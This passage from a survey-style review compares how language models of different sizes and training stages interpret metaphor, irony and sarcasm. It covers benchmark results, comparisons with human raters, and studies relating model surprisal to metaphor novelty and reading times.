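| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 66.7 | 49.3 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 76.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 85.0 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 73.7 |

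Metaphor scores rose with every increase in size. Irony scores barely moved between the two smaller models of each family and then rose by 12 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen3. These scores are imprecise because the test used only 20 metaphors and 25 ironic remarks, each with three wordings of the prompt. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose size is not public, scored 98.3% on metaphor and 97.3% on irony.

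Step-by-step prompting changed the overall averages by between −1.3 and +4.9 points, with no clear relation to model size. It also slightly raised the share of errors in which a model took a remark literally. Telling the model to consider the speaker's beliefs and intentions lowered that share and added more than three points for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some let the user turn this off. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimized reasoning in newer models to keep it from interfering with the prompts. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Fig-QA by 10.7 points, and the gain was significant at every size from 4 to 32 billion. For comparison, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter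 versions of the older Qwen 2.5 differed by 13 points on the same data set.

On a test of indirect answers, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 76.5% to 83.5%. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 83.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. With reasoning, the smaller model matched the larger one, although the margin of error on the smaller model's gain just includes zero.

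However, reasoning made models more literal about logical words. People who hear "Some boys play" usually infer that not all of them do. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B accepted that inference 28 percentage points less often, and Qwen3 32B 51 points less often. Kou and colleagues found a shift toward the literal reading of "some" or "or" in 30 of 40 open models. When they cut off Qwen3 8B's reasoning at different points and forced an answer, it accepted the "not all" inference 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after it finished reasoning.

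Qwen3's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter version differently from the smaller ones, so the Qwen3 results don't show that larger models become more literal. Two other families each include two sizes trained with the same recipe. Reasoning reduced the everyday reading of "some" only in the larger OLMo 3 model, whereas in OpenAI's gpt-oss the drop was significant only in the smaller one.

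### Instruction tuning against size

Instruction tuning changes the model, but it often affects scores the way a better prompt does, by making the task clear. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of instruction tuning and model size on how well models understood 600 indirect answers. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and Juan says "I have to work". A model is right if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes" as the meaning of the reply. People got 86.2% right on average. Most of the replies are not figurative, but a model must go beyond the literal words to understand them, as it must with sarcasm.

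The cleanest comparison is between two 52-billion-parameter models from Cohere, one an instruction-tuned version of the other. With five solved examples in the prompt, the original scored 65.1% and the tuned version 75.4%. The tuned version also beat GPT-3, which scored 68.7% with no instruction tuning and about three times as many parameters (175 billion).

Much of that advantage may have come from the prompt format. Without examples, Cohere's tuned model scored 60.2%, barely ahead of the original's 58.5%. A single example raised its score to 72.8%. When Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random answers, the score did not fall, so the examples mainly showed the model that it should reply "yes" or "no".

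Larger models still scored higher after instruction tuning. Without examples, OpenAI's first instruction-tuned GPT-3 series scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3% from smallest to largest. The smallest did no better than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 57.7%, so it was too small to benefit from instruction tuning.

Ruis and colleagues estimated that accuracy rose by 0.15 points per billion parameters in Cohere's tuned models and 0.04 in the original GPT-3. They extended those lines to predict that the tuned models would reach human-level accuracy at 125 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 642 billion. The forecast exaggerates the difference, because each added billion raises accuracy less in a model that is already large, and GPT-3's line extends to much larger models. The same figures work out to a gain of about 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters for the tuned models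 and 5 for GPT-3.

Better pretraining has since produced some of the gains that came from tuning and examples. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test without examples on newer models that had no instruction tuning. Qwen3 scored 63.8% with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.3% with 1.7 billion and 69.5% with 4 billion. Even the smallest of these beat the original GPT-3, which is nearly 300 times larger. OLMo 2 scored 71.7% at 7 billion parameters, 70.5% at 13 billion and 75.5% at 32 billion, so its largest version matched Cohere's tuned model.

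Later training made a bigger difference when models had to explain a remark in their own words. Yu and colleagues collected pairs of replies with the same basic meaning, some of them sarcastic, and asked each model why a speaker might prefer one to the other. GPT-4.1 then judged which explanations were better. After instruction tuning and training on human preferences, Llama 3.1 8B beat its pretrained version in 83.6% of comparisons. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one in 66%, so on this measure further training made more difference than a ninefold increase in size. GPT-4.1 may favor the polished style that such training produces, which could explain part of the advantage, but its choices agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

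Further training can make a model interpret some language more literally. Kou and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B at different stages of its training, without letting it reason first. Fine-tuning on examples of written reasoning raised its accuracy on indirect answers from 67.0% to 76.8%. After the same step, it inferred "not all" from "some" only 39.7% of the time, down from 75.6%.

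## Direct comparisons with people

With question-answer scoring, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B matched people on Fig-QA, but the task is to pick one of two paraphrases, which is easier than explaining a metaphor. Researchers have also asked models to write their own interpretations, given them a test designed for children, and compared their sentence ratings with volunteers' ratings. Results can differ sharply between tests. In 2023, GPT-4 explained poetic metaphors better than college students but scored far below children aged 8 to 10 on questions about sarcasm.

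### Interpretations in the model's own words

Free interpretation tests whether a model can produce a meaning without seeing candidates, but the score depends on the grader. GPT-3 Davinci's continuations of Fig-QA sentences were correct about half the time, and several grading choices by Liu and colleagues favored the model. They accepted sensible readings that differed from the original paraphrase, left out sentences that were ambiguous without context, and graded only the first sentence of each continuation, because Davinci often contradicted itself in the next one.

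The three graders agreed only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so Davinci's score is based on their majority verdicts. They graded no human-written interpretations, so the score has no human baseline. It also isn't comparable with 50% on the two-option version of Fig-QA, because random guessing would almost never produce a correct explanation.

*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, by Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak, compared GPT-4 with people, starting with Fig-QA. When asked which of the two paraphrases was the better interpretation, GPT-4 got 91.27% right, compared with 94.42% for the human volunteers. On 3.35% of the questions it replied that neither paraphrase was right, and the researchers counted those replies as errors. Without them, its accuracy would be 94.4%. The most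 comparable human figure is 95.39%, which people scored when they left out items they were unsure of.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because its training text ended in September 2021 and Fig-QA went online in June 2022. Its 23-point lead over Davinci is weak evidence about the effect of size, though, because Davinci's score came from likelihood scoring and GPT-4 was also further trained to follow instructions. The researchers' figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is not official.

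Their main experiment used 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry. A literary expert collected them from more than 65 poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the researchers put each into the form "X is Y", and translators translated them into English. One became "A cemetery is a sad theatre." GPT-4 and 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles explained each metaphor in a short sentence. The instructions called the metaphors "expressions" and never mentioned metaphor.

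Three undergraduates graded the answers in shuffled order, without knowing that a program had written any of them. An answer earned 2 points if it applied a fitting property of the source to the target, 1 point if the property fitted less well, and no points if it was blank or made no comparison. GPT-4 scored higher than all 39 students. The statistical evidence is weaker than this result suggests, because GPT-4 counted as a single participant and the difference between it and the students only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045).

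The researchers also reversed the metaphors, so that "A man is a butterfly" became "A butterfly is a man". Readers who assume that a speaker is trying to make sense often turn such a sentence back around and explain how a man resembles a butterfly. The students did this for 50% of the reversed metaphors and GPT-4 for 56%. They also tended to do it for the same ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across the 55 items. This correlation is better evidence of similar interpretation than the average scores, because equal averages could come from quite different answers.

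Memorization is again the main worry, and the researchers checked for it. GPT-4 responded that it could analyze 14 of the original poems but couldn't supply the missing lines of any of them. The researchers also searched online and found 19 of the 55 translated metaphors in texts published before 2022. Both GPT-4 and the students scored higher on those 19, but GPT-4's advantage was no larger than on the other 36.

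The choice of human participants matters more. The undergraduates took part for course credit, were given 55 expressions, and scored zero for any answer they left blank. GPT-4 beat them, but careful readers of poetry would set a higher standard.

In a more demanding test, GPT-4 interpreted eight short poems, six of them unpublished and two published after its training cutoff. The poet and editor Koon Woon graded the interpretations without knowing their source and rated seven "excellent" and one "good". Woon had written three of the poems and so knew exactly what they meant. After grading the last interpretation, Woon remarked that the interpretations were correct but had no flair, and guessed that the critic might be an AI program. No person interpreted the same poems, so the grades don't show how GPT-4 compares with a human critic.

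People were still better than strong models at open-ended interpretation of metaphors in videos. *MetaphorVU* (2026) compared model interpretations with ones that people wrote for a sample of 100 clips. People averaged 83.4 points, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 63.8, OpenAI's GPT-5 63.7 and the older GPT-4o 56.8. People did better on all eight types of metaphor in the test. A model has to recognize what is happening on screen before it can interpret it, so some of the 20-point gap may come from errors in recognizing the video's content rather than in understanding metaphor.

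### A screening test for children

Tests designed for people come with human scores to compare models against. Taeko Adachi and colleagues in Japan devised the Metaphor and Sarcasm Scenario Test to help distinguish children with what doctors then called Asperger syndrome from children with similar behavior, such as those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Children with Asperger syndrome often understood metaphors but had trouble with sarcasm. Yakura (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, gave the test to six models.

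The test has five questions about metaphor and five about sarcasm, each with five options, including "Don't know". In one sarcasm question, an old lady walks into an old man's overgrown garden and says what a beautiful garden it is. The right answer is that she thinks the garden is messy. None of the six models chose this answer, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered "lovely".

| Model | Parameters | Metaphor (out of 5) | Sarcasm (out of 5) |
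|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0 | 12 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 4 | 1 |
| Children aged 8 to 10 (average) | | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Yakura concluded that metaphor comprehension improves with model size but sarcasm comprehension does not. The evidence on metaphor is very thin, because each step up in size within the Llama 2 family added only one correct answer. Results on individual questions were also inconsistent, as the 13-billion-parameter model missed the only metaphor question that the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly, and GPT-4 missed one that both larger Llama models got right. GPT-4's size is uncertain too, because Yakura took its parameter count from an online article.

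The sarcasm result is stronger, at least for these six models. Together they answered 5 of 30 sarcasm questions correctly, or 17%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The 199 children without intellectual disability got 66% right, and a group of 66 children diagnosed with Asperger syndrome averaged 1.8 out of 5, or 36%. Any one model's score could still be bad luck, since a model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly would get 0 or 1 out of 5 about a third of the time.

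Yakura suggests that understanding sarcasm requires emotional intelligence, which text alone may not teach, and that training models to avoid biased answers may make them worse at judging what a speaker feels. Ten questions can't test either explanation. But if sarcasm needed a different kind of training, later models trained in much the same way should still fail at it, and many do not.

### Sarcasm and size in newer tests

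*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) used a far larger test, with 3,406 replies from political discussions on Reddit. The writers of half the replies had marked them as sarcastic by adding "/s", a common online sign for sarcasm. The model received the discussion thread and the reply, and had to answer yes or no to whether the reply was sarcastic. Five people who did the same task averaged 83% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 85% of the time.

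After fine-tuning on replies from the same source, accuracy rose with size within the GPT-3 family and within the Llama 2 family.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.4 billion | 73.8% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 75.5% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 78.1% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 83.5% |

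Among the GPT-3 models, sarcasm scores rose by only about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, though all the differences between sizes were statistically significant. Both Llama 2 models beat Davinci with a small fraction of its parameters. Gole and Miranskyy tried 216 combinations of size and training settings for Llama 2 but only the default settings for GPT-3, which may explain part of that lead and probably inflates the best Llama 2 score a little. Across the Llama 2 runs, the larger model scored about 0.6 points higher on average.

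The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 therefore matched the average person. However, the models had 13,668 labeled replies to learn from and may have picked up the phrases that sarcastic Reddit users favor. Some of Llama 2's errors came from missing background knowledge. It missed the sarcasm in "I'm officially an atheist now", a reply to news that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton. The joke probably depends on knowing that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*.

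Without fine-tuning, most of the models did no better than always answering "sarcastic", which would score 50%. Three versions of GPT-4 released during 2023 scored 59.9%, 70.1% and 71.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 59.2% in its March 2023 version to 50.0% in June, then rose to 57.8% in November. A new release could therefore change a model's sarcasm score by as much as Davinci's lead over Ada after fine-tuning, so one release's score does not reliably predict the next's.

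Models from 2025 did much better on a different test. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 inexpensive models sort short posts about academic research into five categories, including genuine praise, genuine criticism and sarcastic criticism. The sarcastic posts lavish praise on weak research, such as a study that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100.

The models differed most on sarcasm. On a balanced set of 500 posts, they recognized an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% for the other four categories. The middle half of the models ranged from 14% to 92.5% on sarcasm. Haman then assembled another 500 sarcastic posts, all of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick recognized all of these, GPT-5 Mini 99.0%, and GLM 4, with 32 billion parameters, 98.8%. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters,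 recognized 4%, although it had sorted 76% of the balanced set correctly. The strongest models also sorted almost all the posts in the balanced set correctly, so they were not simply calling everything sarcastic.

These scores do not show that the models match people. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post entered the test only if both models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on its category. Haman checked all 1,000 labels, but nobody tested a group of people on the posts. The near-perfect scores mean that cheap models agree with expensive ones on clear cases. They do rule out the idea that language models in general read sarcastic praise literally, as GPT-4 did with the garden.

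The contrast between 3 and 32 billion parameters also fits the results of Cao and colleagues, in which irony scores hardly changed between the two smaller models of each family and rose sharply in the largest. Sarcasm may need a larger model than metaphor does, and Yakura's largest models may have been too early or too weak to show this. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), however, concludes that added scale does not guarantee an understanding of sarcasm, particularly when a remark, like the Morgan Freeman joke, depends on cultural background or on a clash between the words and the situation.

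Newer models also do well on tests of implied meaning more generally. Gemini 3.5 Flash got nearly all the ironic remarks right in Cao and colleagues' small English test. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), GPT-5 scored 81% to 83% on a Slovene test, compared with 85% for people.

### Averages and patterns in ratings

Besides scoring answers as right or wrong, researchers can compare interpretations by asking people and models to rate sentences on a scale. The ratings measure whether people and models respond to the sentences similarly, even when there is no correct answer.

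In *Can LLMs Interpret Figurative Language as Humans Do?* (Bollepally, Sloman-Moll and Yamauchi, 2026), 211 American undergraduates and several models rated sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or how positive a sentence was. The 240 sentences covered six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were ordinary examples, such as the idiom "Just bite the bullet", and half were altered to remove the key feature, such as "eat the bullet".

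The researchers compared the ratings in two ways. First they averaged the ratings within each category, which gave 40 averages for people and 40 for the model, and correlated the two lists. Then they looked at the structure of the ratings. Each sentence has 40 ratings, so two sentences A and B are a certain distance apart:

d(A, B) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₄₀ − b₄₀)²)

The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of sentences, with similarly rated sentences closer together. They did this once with the human ratings and once with the model's, then correlated the two sets of distances.

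The two measures can disagree. Suppose people rate three idioms 2, 2 and 8 for positivity, and a model rates them 2, 8 and 2. Both sets of ratings average 4, but people's ratings group the first idiom with the second, while the model's group it with the third.

The table gives the overall correlations with human ratings when the prompt asked for a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason. The last row compares two random halves of the human group and gives the range across categories.

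| Model | Parameters | Averages | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| People with other people | | 0.95–1.00 | 0.75–0.85 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that the models resemble people on the surface but differ in the underlying structure, most of all for idioms and slang. The correlations for structure are lower, but people also agree less with one another on structure than on averages, and GPT-4 falls short of the human level by about the same amount on both measures. Some questions concern the rater's own life, such as whether a sentence is relevant to the rater, so a model may answer differently from a student without misunderstanding the sentence.

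The researchers also report that agreement with people does not depend on model size, based on three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters that showed no steady improvement. From the 27- to the 31-billion model, the structural correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang and from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm. For emotional sentences, it fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. The models are also from three generations of Gemma (2, 3 and 4), so the comparison mixes size with changes in training. Training is the more likely cause of the rise for slang and sarcasm, since the two larger models are nearly the same size. The smallest of the four models in the table did worst, but each comes from a different developer, so they can't settle the question either.

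Ratings of metaphors alone have produced opposite findings about size. Psychologists often need such ratings, called norms, to choose materials for experiments, and models could supply them cheaply. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o rate 687 English and Italian metaphors, mainly for how familiar they were and how easily they called up a mental picture. To get a finer score than a whole number, the researchers weighted the model's three most likely ratings by their probabilities. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 2 a probability of 0.768, 3 a probability of 0.195 and 1 a probability of 0.037, so its rating was

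2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

The larger models agreed better with human ratings. The models' ratings predicted how quickly people responded to metaphors and how strongly their brains responded about as well as human ratings did. Agreement was weaker for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or movement. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, and some of the human ratings were online before the models' training cutoff, so the better agreement could partly reflect newer training or memorized ratings.

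Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, found no consistent relationship between model size and agreement with human ratings among eight open-weight models. The study used 300 two-word metaphors, such as "sharp mind", that 164 native English speakers had rated. The models rated each phrase's familiarity, metaphoricity (how clearly it is figurative rather than literal) and aptness (how well "sharp" captures something important about a mind). The table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings. For familiarity and aptness, the phrases appeared without a surrounding sentence.

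| Model | Parameters | Familiarity | Metaphoricity | Aptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel 1.5 | 15 billion | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
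| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed with people on familiarity and metaphoricity more closely than a model 21 times its size. A model can estimate how familiar a phrase is from how often its words occur together, and a medium-sized model's training data already includes enough text for that.

Aptness requires a judgment about how the two halves of a metaphor relate, and every model did worse on it. It is also the only measure with a hint of a size effect. The three smallest models scored between 0.29 and 0.39, while four of the five larger ones scored 0.46 or 0.47. With eight models from seven developers, this could easily be coincidence, and the gain appears to stop at about 70 billion parameters. The pattern was even weaker in the set with sentences added, where Qwen3 and DeepSeek both scored 0.41.

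Parameter counts are also a rough guide to these models. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, yet it did as well as Llama 3.3, which uses all 70 billion.

Pissani and colleagues also found that the models favored the ends of the rating scale, while people used its whole range. On a set of 24 metaphors from an earlier reading experiment, three models gave every phrase the same aptness rating. In that experiment, people were slower to finish a sentence when a more concrete metaphor, such as "early bird", came with a distracting word related to its literal meaning, such as "fly". None of the eight models' concreteness ratings reproduced this effect.

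## Predicting human judgments of novelty from word probabilities

Rating a metaphor on a scale, as in the work of Pissani and colleagues, requires a model to follow instructions as well as judge the metaphor. Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to the words in a sentence avoids the need for instructions. In two 2026 studies, researchers compared these probabilities with people's judgments of a metaphor's novelty. On ordinary text, smaller models' probabilities matched people's judgments better, although larger models are usually more accurate on tests such as Fig-QA.

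### Surprisal and "the arrested water"

"The arrested water shone and danced" comes from A. S. Byatt's novel *Still Life*. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, report that the smallest version of GPT-2 gives "arrested" a surprisal of 6.88. Undoing the negative logarithm gives the word's probability:

P("arrested") = e^(−6.88) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand.

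Surprisal theory, an influential account of reading, holds that the less predictable a word is, the more effort it takes to process. A novel metaphor puts a word where readers seldom see it, so its surprisal should be high. In "Upon hearing the news my spirits sank", GPT-2 gives "sank" a surprisal of 4.36, a probability of about 1.3%. In "Upon having the data my prediction sank", the surprisal is 10.28, a probability of about one in 29,000.

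Surprisal can also be high for reasons unrelated to metaphor. A rare word is improbable almost everywhere, and the first word of a sentence is hard to predict whatever it means. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so it predicts "arrested" from "The" alone. The figure of 6.88 therefore cannot reflect the odd pairing of "arrested" with "water".

Momen and colleagues tried to fix this with a second measure they call cloze surprisal. They showed the model the sentence with a blank in place of "arrested", followed by the complete sentence, and measured the word's surprisal in the second version. With "water" already in the context, the surprisal of "arrested" rose to 13.76, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million.

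### Opposite trends in natural and constructed sentences

Momen and colleagues tested ten base models (without instruction tuning) from three families. Two of their four data sets use the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, which contains 15,155 metaphorical nouns, verbs and other content words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation.

For one set of labels, annotators saw four metaphors at a time and chose the most novel and the most conventional. Their choices gave each word a score from −1 (most conventional) to +1 (most novel), and 353 words scored at least 0.5, the cutoff for "novel". "Arrested" scored 0.417, so it counts as conventional. For the other set, researchers marked a metaphor as novel if its meaning was missing from the dictionary, which gave 409 novel words.

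The other two data sets contain constructed sentences that use the same word in both a conventional and a novel metaphor. Vicky Lai and colleagues wrote 104 such pairs for a 2009 study of brain responses, including the two sentences with "sank". GPT-4o wrote the second set, 200 sentences built around ten words.

To compare surprisal with the labels, Momen and colleagues used the rank-biserial correlation. Pick one novel and one conventional metaphor at random. The correlation is

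r = P(the novel one has higher surprisal) − P(the conventional one has higher surprisal)

The rank-biserial correlation r is the probability that a randomly chosen novel metaphor has higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one, minus the probability that it has lower surprisal. It is 1 if every novel metaphor has higher surprisal than every conventional one, and 0 if surprisal doesn't help tell them apart. For the smallest GPT-2 and the annotators' scores, the two probabilities are 0.819 and 0.181, so r is 0.638.

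| Model | Parameters | Natural text, human scores | Natural text, dictionary | Constructed, Lai | Constructed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | .638 | .581 | .276 | .511 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 billion | .600 | .557 | .362 | .586 |
| GPT-2 | 0.77 billion | .585 | .539 | .397 | .629 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | .566 | .539 | .414 | .587 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | .532 | .480 | .450 | .508 |
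| Llama 3 | 3 billion | .502 | .446 | .451 | .511 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | .488 | .431 | .483 | .557 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | .598 | .543 | .374 | .382 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | .502 | .456 | .494 | .469 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | .470 | .430 | .504 | .536 |

On natural text, the correlation with human novelty scores fell with every increase in model size, from .638 to .566 for GPT-2 and from .598 to .470 for Qwen, a pattern called inverse scaling. On the constructed sentences, the correlation rose with size, except for the largest GPT-2 on the GPT-4o sentences. For Qwen on Lai's set, it rose from .374 to .504. That set has only 208 sentences, so each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, and the agreement among all three model families is better evidence of the trend than any single increase.

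Momen and colleagues attribute the contrast to word frequency. In the corpus, people tend to rate rare words as novel, but large models predict rare words unusually well and so give them lower surprisal. Some of the human scores look like reactions to rare words. "Prying" scored 0.588 in a sentence about the "prying eyes" of submarine captains, although "prying eyes" is a stock phrase. In the constructed sets, each word appears in both kinds of metaphor, so its frequency can't distinguish them. The model has to use the context, which larger models do better.

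Position in the sentence may also contribute. In Lai's sentences the metaphorical word always comes last, so the model has seen the whole context. In the corpus, the context that makes a metaphor novel often comes later, as with "water". Cloze surprisal, which lets the model see the whole sentence, provides a partial check. It reduced the small models' advantage but did not remove it. With cloze surprisal, Qwen's correlation with the human scores fell from .577 to .528 as size increased, less than half the drop without it, while GPT-2's fell from .687 to .629.

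### Pythia and the effect of word frequency

The developers of the three families did not fully disclose their training text, so these models don't provide a clean test of frequency. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, therefore used eight of EleutherAI's Pythia models. These range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, which makes them one of the best available tests of the effect of size. The developers also saved 154 copies of each model during training.

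Momen and Zarrieß used the corpus's human novelty scores and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rank-biserial correlations. They estimated each word's frequency in general English and ranked the words from common to rare.

| Pythia parameters | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and word rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | .453 | .572 |
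| 160 million | .425 | .533 |
| 410 million | .374 | .467 |
| 1 billion | .359 | .449 |
| 1.4 billion | .344 | .434 |
| 2.8 billion | .336 | .421 |
| 6.9 billion | .322 | .404 |
| 12 billion | .312 | .396 |

Word rarity alone, measured by word frequency, had a correlation of .664 with people's novelty scores, well above the best result for any model that had finished training on 300 billion tokens. Surprisal from larger models correlated less with both word rarity and the novelty scores.

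The saved copies of the smallest model show the same connection during training. The correlation between its surprisal and novelty was .435 after 64 training steps, peaked at .618 after 128 steps (about 268 million tokens), then fell and settled around .45. Surprisal's correlation with word frequency in the training text also peaked at 128 steps, at .953, when the model had learned little more than which words are common.

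The published correlations also allow an estimate of how much surprisal adds once frequency is taken into account. If s is surprisal, n is novelty and f is word rarity, the partial correlation is

r(s, n given f) = (r_sn − r_sf × r_nf) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_nf²))

For the 70-million-parameter model this gives (.453 − .572 × .664) / .613, or about .12, and for the 12-billion-parameter model it gives .07. The gap shrinks from .14 to .05, so frequency accounts for about two-thirds of the small model's advantage. The same calculation for the small model after 128 steps gives .09, which is lower than at the end of training, so the early peak came from word frequency rather than a better grasp of context.

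Frequency is limited as an explanation of novelty. It gives "sank" the same value in both of Lai's sentences, so it can do no better than chance on that set. Its success in predicting the corpus scores may have more to do with how annotators made quick comparisons between unrelated sentences than with metaphor. Momen and Zarrieß call for ratings based on a clearer theory of novelty. They also tracked training only for the smallest model, so the larger ones may have developed differently.

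### The dispute over reading times

Researchers who study reading had already run into inverse scaling. They measure how long people spend on each word, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal the next word. They then fit a statistical model that predicts these times from simple features such as word length, and fit it again with a language model's surprisal added. The improvement in fit is

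ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

A larger ΔLL means that surprisal does more to explain how long people take.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters. On both short stories and newspaper editorials, the smallest model in each family fit reading times best. The larger models gave nouns and adjectives, especially names, too high a probability, so their surprisal underestimated how long people spent reading them.

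Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*. They trained 104 models from scratch in 13 languages, and in 11 of those languages the models that predicted text better also fit reading times better. The models all had the same six-layer design and differed in how much text they learned from, so the study did not test the effect of parameter count. The researchers acknowledge that their best models were far weaker than Oh and Schuler's.

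The two results can both be right. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, examined Pythia models during training and found that most fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, when model size made no systematic difference. After the full 300 billion tokens, fit worsened with every increase in size. Among models they trained that were smaller than any in the Pythia suite, the very smallest fit worse than slightly larger ones. As models get better at predicting words, their fit to reading times therefore improves up to a point and then worsens. Most of the models in the 2023 multilingual study were trained on too little text to reach that point.

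Wilcox and colleagues had raised another possibility, that large models had memorized the reading materials during training, although their own experiment found no sign of this. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested it more directly by training three models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with the reading materials. The larger models still fit worse on all five sets of reading times. Adding the materials to the training text made the fit decline more steeply with model size, so leaked text could exaggerate the effect but does not cause it.

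Word frequency again explains much of the pattern. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that inverse scaling was strongest for the rarest fifth of words. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that Pythia models fit reading times best when their surprisal most resembled simple statistics on single words, pairs and triples. They suggest that readers' eyes often move on before they have fully worked out the sentence so far, so they rely on expectations from the last word or two.

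However, the explanation does not cover every text. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with Chinese speakers' reading times. The table gives ΔLL for the total time spent on each word, averaged over the later part of training. ΔLL depends on the number of observations, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

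| Parameters | Detective novel | News reports | Encyclopedia-style passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2642 | 396 | 28 |

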